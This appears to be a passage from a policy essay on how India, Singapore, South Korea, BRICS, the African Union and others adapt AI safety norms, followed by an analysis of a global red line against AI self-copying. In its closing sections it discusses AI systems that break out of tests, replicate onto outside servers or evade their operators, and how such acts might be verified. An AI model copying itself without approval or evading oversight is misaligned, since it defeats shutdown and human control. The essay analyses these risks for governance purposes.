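| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm | Severe risks, in the ministers' statement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
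| Main promises | State-led testing of new models | Companies set thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them | A platform for public-interest AI, studies of energy and jobs | Data on AI use, tests in more languages, shared repositories |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 92 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund |

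The counts are a rough guide because the declarations differ in length. Two of the six references in the Paris declaration seem to be the word "safe" in a list of adjectives, and another is the name of the Bletchley summit. The summits' titles changed before their declarations did. Only Bletchley had "safety" in its name, and the leaders at Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, already called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

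### What had already changed in Paris

The French organisers wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality" (*Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*). The signatories of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement set six priorities: access, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They gave "Trust and Safety" one short paragraph, where they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control.

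On catastrophic risk, the declarations had changed completely by February 2025. India took an active part. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names India as co-chair in its heading. Abhishek Singh, an official in India's electronics ministry, also led the working group on governance with a French diplomat. Its members came from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months (Singh and Verdier, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

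Britain and the United States also moved away from the word "safety". According to Basu, Vice President JD Vance made clear in Paris that the American priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. Britain complained that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. Days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

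Both institutes had dropped the word "safety" but kept part of the safety norm, as they still tested models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. At the summits, governments had stopped discussing such testing before they stopped using the word.

### People, planet and progress in New Delhi

India organised its summit around three *sutras*, or guiding principles: people, planet and progress. Under these, seven *chakras*, or working groups, covered human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 visitors, 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Companies announced over $200 billion of investment, including data centres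 from the Indian groups Reliance and Adani. A host that hopes for such announcements has little reason to emphasise catastrophic risk in the summit's title.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It has a section for each of the seven themes, in which governments mostly "take note" of a new platform or set of principles. One of these is the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy. For instance, it describes how Indian courts use Adalat AI, a tool now being tested in Africa. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

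Governments dealt with risk under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". They wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policies. They did not name any dangerous capabilities or set any thresholds or tests. They also left out human rights, which the Paris statement had mentioned several times.

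The "Safe and Trusted AI" working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing AI systems, intended especially for poorer countries. The declaration uses "secure" instead of "safe", and the store appears to have been renamed the "Trusted AI Commons". Singh and colleagues take the proposal as a sign that India remained committed to safety even though it did not push for the word.

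India's government held the New Delhi Declaration back for a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report. The declaration had 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 a few days later (Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, were missing from an early list of 89. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the summit's text on access to computing power, data and models, although it is also voluntary.

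Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI (TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). They promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in neglected languages and cultural settings. The companies kept the term "frontier AI" from the Seoul summit but promised nothing about dangerous capabilities.

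### India's rules at home

India's domestic policy is more explicit about loss of control than the declaration from the summit it hosted. China's safety framework likewise went further than its diplomats' action plan. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted for the electronics ministry, lists loss of control among six kinds of AI risk. The committee warned that advanced systems might create covert ways of communicating and work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". It recommended human review at critical decision points and automatic "circuit breakers" where machines act too fast for that review.

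The circuit breakers are for cases such as high-speed share trading, and the guidelines' main principles also came from finance. The committee adapted these principles, seven *sutras* (separate from the summit's three), from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. This is a clear case of what Acharya calls grafting, since Indian officials took rules from a regulator they already trusted and extended them to a new danger.

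They also left out a great deal. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law for now. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, and to concentrate on "real and present harm". It set no threshold at which a developer must withhold a model.

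The committee wanted India to assess AI risk using evidence of harm, collected in a national database of incidents. This is sensible for deepfakes and biased hiring tools, whose victims can be counted, but it is a poor way to prepare for a first catastrophe, because there would be no such incidents to record until it was too late. Including near misses in the database, such as the break-outs from testing in summer 2026, could partly fill this gap.

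The IndiaAI Safety Institute's job is to test systems, draft standards and advise ministries. Enforcement stays with existing regulators, such as the central bank. The institute also represents India in the international network of such institutes, where the committee asked it to speak for "scale, diversity and inclusion". An existing policy has therefore gained a new body and new tasks, which is one of Acharya's stronger signs of localization, though the institute cannot stop a release.

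The Indian government puts most of its effort into widening access to AI. By February 2026 it had made more than 38,000 AI chips available at subsidised prices and collected over 9,500 datasets on a national platform, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). It is supporting start-ups that build Indian models, and it wants to combine AI with the digital identity and payment systems that already reach most citizens. Voice tools in local languages are central to this because they could let people who cannot read English, or cannot read at all, ask about a crop disease or a pension.

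### Displaced, widened or held together

Western critics mostly think the summits have lost sight of safety. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that the summit's lack of focus would make concrete results unlikely. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said that "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and, he feared, from the agenda. His group held its own event in Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio warned that AI would match people at most mental tasks within years (Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks*). Summit participants could therefore still hear about frontier risk, but governments weren't negotiating over it.

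Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India sees the change as a gain. She argues that the summit showed that the developers of frontier models need not define the global discussion alone, and that rules for AI should not entrench the current concentration of power over it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the company commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" (Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026)). Carnegie India helped to prepare one of the working groups, so its scholars were partly judging their own work, but their argument should still be considered on its merits.

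The argument is strongest on languages. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison when asked in English but answers when asked in Marathi. Testing it in Marathi would be a safety test by anyone's definition, and companies that test mainly in English would miss the failure. Hundreds of millions of people would also be worse off with a medical chatbot that makes more mistakes in their language than in English.

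But the declaration hardly mentions the harms that matter to most people, which suggests that governments did not widen safety to cover them. It has a passage on AI's demand for energy and resources, but nothing on discrimination, deepfakes or surveillance. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* describes how biased systems could hurt people already disadvantaged by caste or religion in India. It also cites the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, which wants protection for rights built into AI systems at the design stage. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that social impact was never central to these summits and has now been pushed aside as well.

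India did broaden the idea of safety in its own guidelines. The committee discussed deepfakes that target women, recommendation systems that exploit children, and AI that could reveal the sex of a foetus and so help parents abort girls, but the declaration included none of these concerns.

Another defence of the summit is that it kept rival governments together. Tejas Bharadwaj, also of Carnegie India, credits India with balancing very different approaches to AI, and notes that the United States and Britain signed after refusing in Paris. India's statement suited Washington better than the Paris one because it left out human rights and global governance and made every measure voluntary. Both statements left out catastrophic risk, so that omission cannot explain the American signature. The American delegation still said it strongly disagreed with any global governance of AI. Sriram Krishnan,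 a White House adviser, told the summit, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same signatures. She told AFP that such wide support, especially from the United States, showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Lokendra Sharma of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, defended the summit more modestly, saying that it was chaotic but more people could get in (Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*).

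The declarations support the critics' view that safety was displaced, although India was only one of several governments responsible. Keeping rival governments in the summits could still prove useful if they later agree there on more demanding commitments. So far, governments that want binding duties have pursued them outside the summit series, as when 21 of them, not including India, called for mandatory testing in September 2026.

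### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its officials chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect Swiss neutrality (ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026)). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that President Guy Parmelin wants to emphasise international law and urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers do not govern AI alone. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss also want the agenda to include developing countries' participation.

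Bharadwaj has suggested that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN that would audit AI models for every country. This would help governments that cannot afford to test models themselves and restore a duty that the last two summits neglected. The official announcement, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), contains no such proposal. It lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "safe" is back, but it describes how people use AI rather than how developers build and test it.

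## How other non-Western states adapt AI safety norms

Most non-Western governments buy their AI from abroad, and they have responded to AI safety norms in different ways. They can be compared by which claims about frontier risk each government accepts, what it adds, what it leaves out, and which institution it wants in charge.

### Singapore: safety as a selling point

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it once people use it. It covers loss of control in a separate section and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

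The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities was easier to agree on because it left out policy, so participants didn't have to decide when a company must stop its work. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals can share without losing an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A warning that a new model could help criminals worldwide would qualify, but methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities might not, because a rival could misuse them.

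A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and an official from India's electronics ministry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent harm were failing too often. It called for researchers to define clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control, and gave similar prominence to harms that people already suffer, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide.

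When she opened that meeting, Singapore's digital minister said the country cannot outspend the largest AI powers, so it wants to attract companies by being a place where people trust AI (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She mentioned loss of control, but her main concerns were public trust, cyberattacks, jobs and dependence on a few foreign suppliers.

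Singapore's approach is an example of localization. Its leaders attached a foreign norm to an established economic strategy, and an existing regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, took on organising the scientific meetings. The government is also starting a scheme to accredit private AI testers. It still encourages domestic testing rather than requiring it, although it signed the September 2026 call for mandatory tests of frontier models. That call places little burden on Singapore, since most of the companies that would have to comply are elsewhere.

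Singapore prefers to belong to many institutions. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding agreement on AI supply chains led by the United States (Ng (2025), in *S'pore signs US-led agreement on AI and tech supply chains*). On 9 September 2026 its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that Singapore was considering an invitation to join WAICO. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian thought membership could give Singapore more say over AI standards if WAICO proved independent, while other analysts warned of American technology sanctions (Yam News's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026)). Singapore had apparently not joined by November, as the number of WAICO's signatories had not changed since August.

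### ASEAN's voluntary guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The voluntary guide gives companies that use AI seven principles, including transparency, safety and accountability. Much of it comes from a framework Singapore first published in 2019. European officials had encouraged Asian governments to follow the EU's draft AI law, but ASEAN's members chose non-binding guidance rather than legal requirements, as they had with cooperative security in the 1990s.

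The ASEAN guide is a clear case of localization, with Singapore as the insider proponent, but it localizes ordinary AI ethics. A 2025 supplement on generative AI deals mainly with false answers, deepfakes, privacy and bias. Frontier risk gets little attention in either text, and that may not change soon. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that Singapore's priority as ASEAN chair in 2027 will be to help more businesses adopt AI.

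ASEAN has no position on WAICO or Pax Silica. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed WAICO's treaty at its founding, while Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica.

### South Korea: a law that no model had triggered

South Korea has gone furthest in writing AI safety norms into law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The EU's AI Act already contained such duties, so South Korea was at most the first single country to adopt them. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible, said more modestly that the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", which presents the law as adopting existing norms.

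The duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as further criteria. If a model must meet all three, the clause has the same weakness as China's definition of unacceptable weapons. In January the South Korean government believed no model anywhere qualified.

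Developers of models that do qualify must identify, assess and reduce the risks, but they do not have to stop at a set level of risk. The penalties are also light. The ministry is generally not investigating or fining anyone for at least the first year. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300), a very small sum for any company that can afford to train such a model.

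South Korea has adopted AI safety norms in a limited form. Its main addition is the promotion of its own AI industry, which the ministry describes as the law's primary purpose. In August, Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, gave another reason to promote the industry. He warned that limits on foreign access to the best models could return at any time, citing an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

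Korean legislators already want to go further. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between late June and early August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The Act excludes defence and security, and in November the government decided to seek a separate law for them (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

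### Brazil and the BRICS statement

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, and the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro that July. They promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but "in accordance with national policies and security considerations". Their examples of misuse were fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and manipulated data.

They also called for caution about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They said they worried that a few actors might own it, which could deepen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence", whereas the governments at Bletchley had worried about AI that nobody controls.

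The leaders added provisions that the frontier texts lack on every country's right to develop AI, decent work, fair payment for authors, open-source development, and technical standards that do not shut out smaller companies. They asked for independent audits to find bias, but not for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they set no threshold for stopping. They also limited the text to civilian AI.

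Acharya's concept of norm subsidiarity fits this well. One of the statement's headings is "Digital Sovereignty and the Right to Development are Central to Global AI Governance". The leaders wanted the UN in charge and wrote that duplication of governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs". A year later, Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and Ethiopia joined China in founding WAICO outside the UN system. They can cite the treaty's promise of "convergence" with UN work, but creating a new organisation is hard to reconcile with their earlier insistence on avoiding duplication.

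Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) emphasises the statement's similarity to China's position. The two clearly overlap on sovereignty, open source and the UN, but the statement's passages on workers and authors sound more like Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). Brazil's domestic plans also owe more to the EU than to China. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's law does, and bans some uses.

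Brazil is therefore localizing European rules at home while practising subsidiarity abroad. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes Brazil's WAICO membership as a hedge between the United States and China, which seems more accurate than a change of sides.

### The African Union

Most of the African Union's (AU) 55 member states have very little of the computing power that frontier AI needs. In July 2024, the AU's Executive Council endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". The strategy aims to capture AI's benefits, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate across the continent.

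The African Union takes AI risk seriously. Its AI strategy calls for member states to protect human rights and adopt technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems. It also covers false information, bias against women, and threats to African languages and cultures. It gives little or no attention to models that deceive their testers or escape control.

In April 2025, about fifty African governments backed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. They proposed a $60 billion fund of public, private and charitable money to pay for computing power, data and training. They also planned an Africa AI Council and a scientific panel of African experts to study AI's risks and opportunities.

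Both texts treat dependence as a central danger and propose African capacity under African direction as the remedy. They therefore fit best under subsidiarity, although the strategy also localizes general AI ethics by tying it to the AU's development plans. If the scientific panel concluded that loss of control threatened Africa, its members could argue the case at home with more authority than a foreign expert. The frontier norm currently has few such insider proponents in Africa.

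Neither text rejects that norm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration. In November 2024 Kenya also helped found an international network of AI safety institutes, alongside Singapore and South Korea, and it later joined WAICO. The AU strategy is guidance, so its members can combine commitments as they like. Outside powers will court them. China has promised to set up AI cooperation centres with regional groupings, including the AU (China Economic Review).

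### The United Arab Emirates and Russia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) adopted the frontier norm largely through its companies. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments, and G42's framework sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. G42 is hard to separate from the state, since its chairman is the country's national security adviser.

Washington's influence on the UAE is clear. The Emirati company G42 cut back its ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the UAE's plans for huge data centres depend on American chips. Yet the UAE also belongs to BRICS, whose leaders put sovereignty first in Rio. It has less reason than Brazil to choose between the two texts, because frontier testing helps reassure its American partners and sovereignty protects the monarchy from outside criticism.

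Russia was absent from Bletchley and Seoul but joined the BRICS statement and WAICO. Its state news agency, TASS, reported the BRICS summit under the headline *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). This is the language of subsidiarity on civilian AI, although Russia is not a weak state.

Russia comes closest to rejecting norms on autonomous weapons, as its UN votes and resistance in Geneva showed, while Brazil wants to begin negotiating a treaty. Both could endorse the same BRICS statement partly because it left out military AI.

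### Why the states differ

| Case | Frontier risks accepted | Added | Left out | Preferred institution | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Misuse and loss of control | Trust as an economic advantage | A binding duty to stop at home | Many forums at once | Localization |
| ASEAN | Few | Business-friendly advice | Frontier tests and thresholds | ASEAN, by consensus | Localization of ordinary AI ethics |
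| South Korea | Risks of the largest models | Support for Korean AI | A fixed point for stopping, and defence | National law | Adoption, in a thin form |
| Brazil and BRICS | Misuse, and "long-term risks" in general | Development, work, open source | Frontier tests, thresholds and military AI | The UN, though several also joined WAICO | Subsidiarity |
| African Union | Few | Computing power, languages, African expertise | Thresholds and a duty to stop | The AU and new African bodies | Subsidiarity |
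| UAE | Biological and cyber misuse, in G42's framework | National investment in AI | A public duty comparable to the companies' promises | Partnerships with American companies | Adoption, through companies |
| Russia | "Long-term risks", through BRICS | Sovereignty | Frontier duties | The UN, BRICS and WAICO | Subsidiarity, but rejection on weapons |

Computing capacity explains part of the pattern. South Korea and the UAE have companies that train large models, so a rule for developers would apply to companies there. Most AU members have no such companies, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would matter little to a government that struggles to supply a data centre with electricity. But Singapore has no leading frontier developer either, and it has done more than any other state discussed here to organise research on loss of control.

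Relations with technology suppliers seem to matter more. Singapore, South Korea and the UAE all rely on American technology and have privileged access to it, and they accept the most of the frontier package. Brazil and many African states also use American cloud services but have less influence over the companies that run them. They invoke sovereignty to ask for better terms. Sanctions have ended Russia's legal access to most advanced American chips, so it has little to gain from reassuring Washington.

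The United States and China are now pressing governments to choose between their AI camps. In August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both (ChinaTechNews, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). Kazakhstan had joined both, while Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had joined neither, according to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026). Shkurti Özdemir argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026) that states are managing their dependence across chips, minerals and legal rules instead of picking a side, which describes Singapore and Brazil well but fits Russia badly.

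Regime type predicts little about who accepts the promise to stop. Companies from the UAE, a monarchy, accepted it, while Brazil, a democracy, signed a statement that did not include it. Regime type may matter more for how a government defines harm, since Brazilian unions and artists can campaign for protection in a way that Russian ones cannot.

Experience with earlier technology rules also influenced how states approached AI. Brazil had already fought drug companies over patents and modelled its data protection law on Europe's, so it was familiar with both resistance and borrowing. The AU adopted a treaty on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications needed to bring it into force. That delay must have made a non-binding strategy look attractive. However, with only seven cases and four overlapping causes, it is impossible to say confidently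 how much each cause contributed.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Critics have long argued that attention to catastrophic risk draws resources away from harms that AI already causes. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, and three co-authors replied to an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. That January, *Time* magazine had reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

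The harms are large. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year, and another estimate that 3.7 billion people do not use the internet. If a small finance ministry has three officials for all digital policy and one spends a month negotiating over superintelligence, that official has a month less to work on mobile-money fraud.

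Poorer states would be least able to absorb an AI catastrophe. An engineered virus or an attack on banking software would cross borders, and countries with few intensive-care beds, engineers or financial reserves would suffer longest. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, rich governments bought most of the early vaccine doses while much of Africa waited. A state without frontier AI developers depends on other governments to make their companies withhold dangerous models.

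This is a good reason for poorer states to want prevention, but it doesn't follow that they should pay for it. Frontier developers can fund their own tests, and supporting a rule that binds them takes a small government some diplomatic time. The strength of the reply also depends on which danger is being considered. Bengio and colleagues think that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. Song and colleagues quoted a survey of the science in which some experts considered loss of control likely within several years and others considered it implausible. A government with three digital officials could reasonably put biological attacks ahead of loss of control.

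Many protections serve both purposes. A hospital that patches its software against criminals is also harder for a runaway AI agent to break into, and a system for reporting deepfake abuse could also take reports of less familiar AI failures. A conflict does arise when safety means restricting access, for example when a developer withholds model weights that a start-up in Nairobi would have used for free. A government asked to support such a restriction could fairly ask for something in return, such as supervised access to the model or a role for its own experts in testing it.

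## What local versions imply for a single global red line

A red line works only if the parties prohibit the same thing. Governments could all endorse the same sentence banning a dangerous AI behaviour, then write it into national laws that forbid different conduct. How much of the ban they still share depends on where those laws overlap and on what kind of agreement connects them.

### One rule in three drafts

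Chinese and Western scientists included the rule "No AI system may copy itself without human approval" in their Beijing red lines, and the Global Call's organisers use it as an example. A model that spreads to other computers is hard to switch off, because shutting down one copy leaves the others running.

The table shows how an American, a Chinese and an Indian official might turn this sentence into law. All three drafts are invented, but each follows a pattern in that country's existing policies.

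| Imaginary drafter | Illustrative rule | Pattern it follows |
|---|---|---|
| American | No frontier model may copy itself to computers outside its developer's control without the developer's approval | American companies' safety frameworks concentrate on the most capable models |
| Chinese | No AI service open to the public may copy itself without its provider's approval | The 2023 rules cover public services and exempt research and development |
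| Indian | No AI system may copy itself without its operator's approval if the copying causes harm | The 2025 guidelines tell regulators to concentrate on "real and present harm" |

Each draft is reasonable. The American one spares small developers, the Chinese one lets researchers study copying in the laboratory, and the Indian one doesn't punish harmless glitches.

The drafters would also have to decide what "approval" means. Cloud services often start extra copies of a program when traffic rises, under a setting that an engineer chose months earlier. If choosing that setting counts as approval, a careless engineer could approve almost anything in advance.

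### What all three drafts forbid

In each of these eight invented cases, an AI system copies itself and nobody has approved it in any sense.

| Case | American draft | Chinese draft | Indian draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A frontier agent in public use copies itself to a hospital's servers and crashes them | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| 2. A frontier agent in public use copies itself to an outside cloud account, and engineers delete the copy before it does harm | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
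| 3. A frontier model under test copies itself to a university's servers and wipes research data | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| 4. A frontier model under test copies itself to an outside cloud account, and engineers delete the copy before it does harm | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| 5. A small public shopping assistant copies itself to customers' phones and destroys their photos | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
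| 6. A small public shopping assistant makes a harmless spare copy on its provider's server | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| 7. A small model under test copies itself to a clinic's computers and crashes them | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| 8. A frontier model under test makes a harmless spare copy on its developer's server | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Each of the three drafts forbids four of the eight cases. Any two drafts share two forbidden cases, but all three forbid only the first. Seven cases are forbidden by at least one draft (4 + 4 + 4 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 7). A treaty against only what the governments all prohibit would therefore cover one case and omit six that at least one draft forbids.

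The list shows that three equally broad rules can have little in common, because a system falls under all three only if it meets every drafter's conditions. China's five-part definition of unacceptable weapons was so narrow for the same reason, since a weapon had to meet all five parts. The list contains one case for every possible combination of verdicts, so it can't show how often real laws would disagree.

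Case 4 most resembles the break-outs of summer 2026, which happened during tests. Only the American draft forbids it. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe should also apply in case 2, before the copy has hurt anyone.

Small amendments would widen the shared ban considerably. If the Indian drafter treated any copy outside the developer's control as a harm in itself, all three drafts would forbid cases 1 and 2. If the Chinese drafter instead removed the exemption for testing, all three would forbid cases 1 and 3. With both changes, the shared ban would cover cases 1 to 4. The Chinese change is plausible, since the third version of TC260's safety framework already treats break-outs from test environments as a danger.

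### Four kinds of agreement

Governments could connect their national rules in at least four ways.

| Design | Definition | Verification | Enforcement | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform text | The same words for everyone | International inspectors | A treaty body and sanctions | States stay out or cheat in secret |
| Shared minimum with national additions | A short common list that national law may extend but not narrow | Joint checks on the common list | National regulators, with complaints between governments | The least willing state sets the minimum |
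| Agreement on the act without agreement on the reason | A precise description of the act | Tests for that act alone | Each state under its own law | A new case arises that the wording did not foresee |
| Matching national rules with mutual checks | Separate laws that give the same verdict on the same cases | Each side examines the other's tests and records | Each government punishes its own companies, and may suspend its rule if the other cheats | One side quietly changes its law, or refuses to admit foreign testers |

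*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an ambitious agreement with one text for all members. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit computing power for AI training, track AI chips and restrict some research, including work that could defeat the agreement's checks. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would stay legal. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The paper acknowledges that outside countries or secret state projects could defeat the agreement, and suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency because the political will for the full version does not exist.

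Chinese officials would probably find it hard to tell chip tracking from the export controls they already resent. A uniform text would still pose a translation problem, because its Chinese version would need a term for loss of control, and *shikong* is ambiguous.

A shared minimum requires less of governments. China could add duties for public chatbots, and India could add compensation for victims. But India could not add the words "if the copying causes harm", because that would narrow the minimum. The difficulty comes earlier, when governments choose the common list. If nobody amends a draft, the list contains only case 1.

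The third design comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people settle a legal dispute by agreeing on a result and a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. American, Chinese and Indian officials might all accept that no AI agent may install a working copy of itself on a computer without the owner's consent. The American might fear losing control of AI, the Chinese official might care about network security and social order, and the Indian official might want to protect people from fraud, but none would have to persuade the others.

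People can also agree on an abstract formula while disagreeing about much else. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) discusses such formulas, including freedom of speech. "AI must remain under human control" is another. Diplomats have produced many sentences like it, but a red line needs agreement on particular acts.

Governments that support a ban on self-copying for different reasons can disagree about how it applies to new cases. Suppose a model trains a smaller model, on its provider's own servers, to continue its task. An official who fears losing control would want to extend the ban to cover this, while one who worries about intrusions into other people's computers would see no violation. Unlike judges, who have to decide the case in front of them, governments can leave the question unsettled for years. This example fits Stimmer's finding that agreement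 on a norm's justification helps make an outcome stable.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", the proposal closest to having countries adopt matching rules. Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Sheehan doubts that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible now. Instead, the two sides could share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator. As a rule of thumb, he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made the adversary's model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

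Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word. He thinks detailed talks usually show whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, though they cannot guarantee action. Such talks fall far short of a mutual check, because an American impressed by Chinese officials would still not know whether a company in Hangzhou had run the test.

### Checking a rule about copying

An inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre whether a model would copy itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by turning policy goals into rules about models, data and code. A rule on copying might require developers to test the final version of each model for self-replication, keep the results and log every transfer of the weights, all of which an inspector could check.

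In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers described three approaches to such checks, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). Each might apply to copying. An inspector could watch the test, a cryptographic record could prove which model took it without revealing the weights, and equipment in the data centre could report large transfers. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

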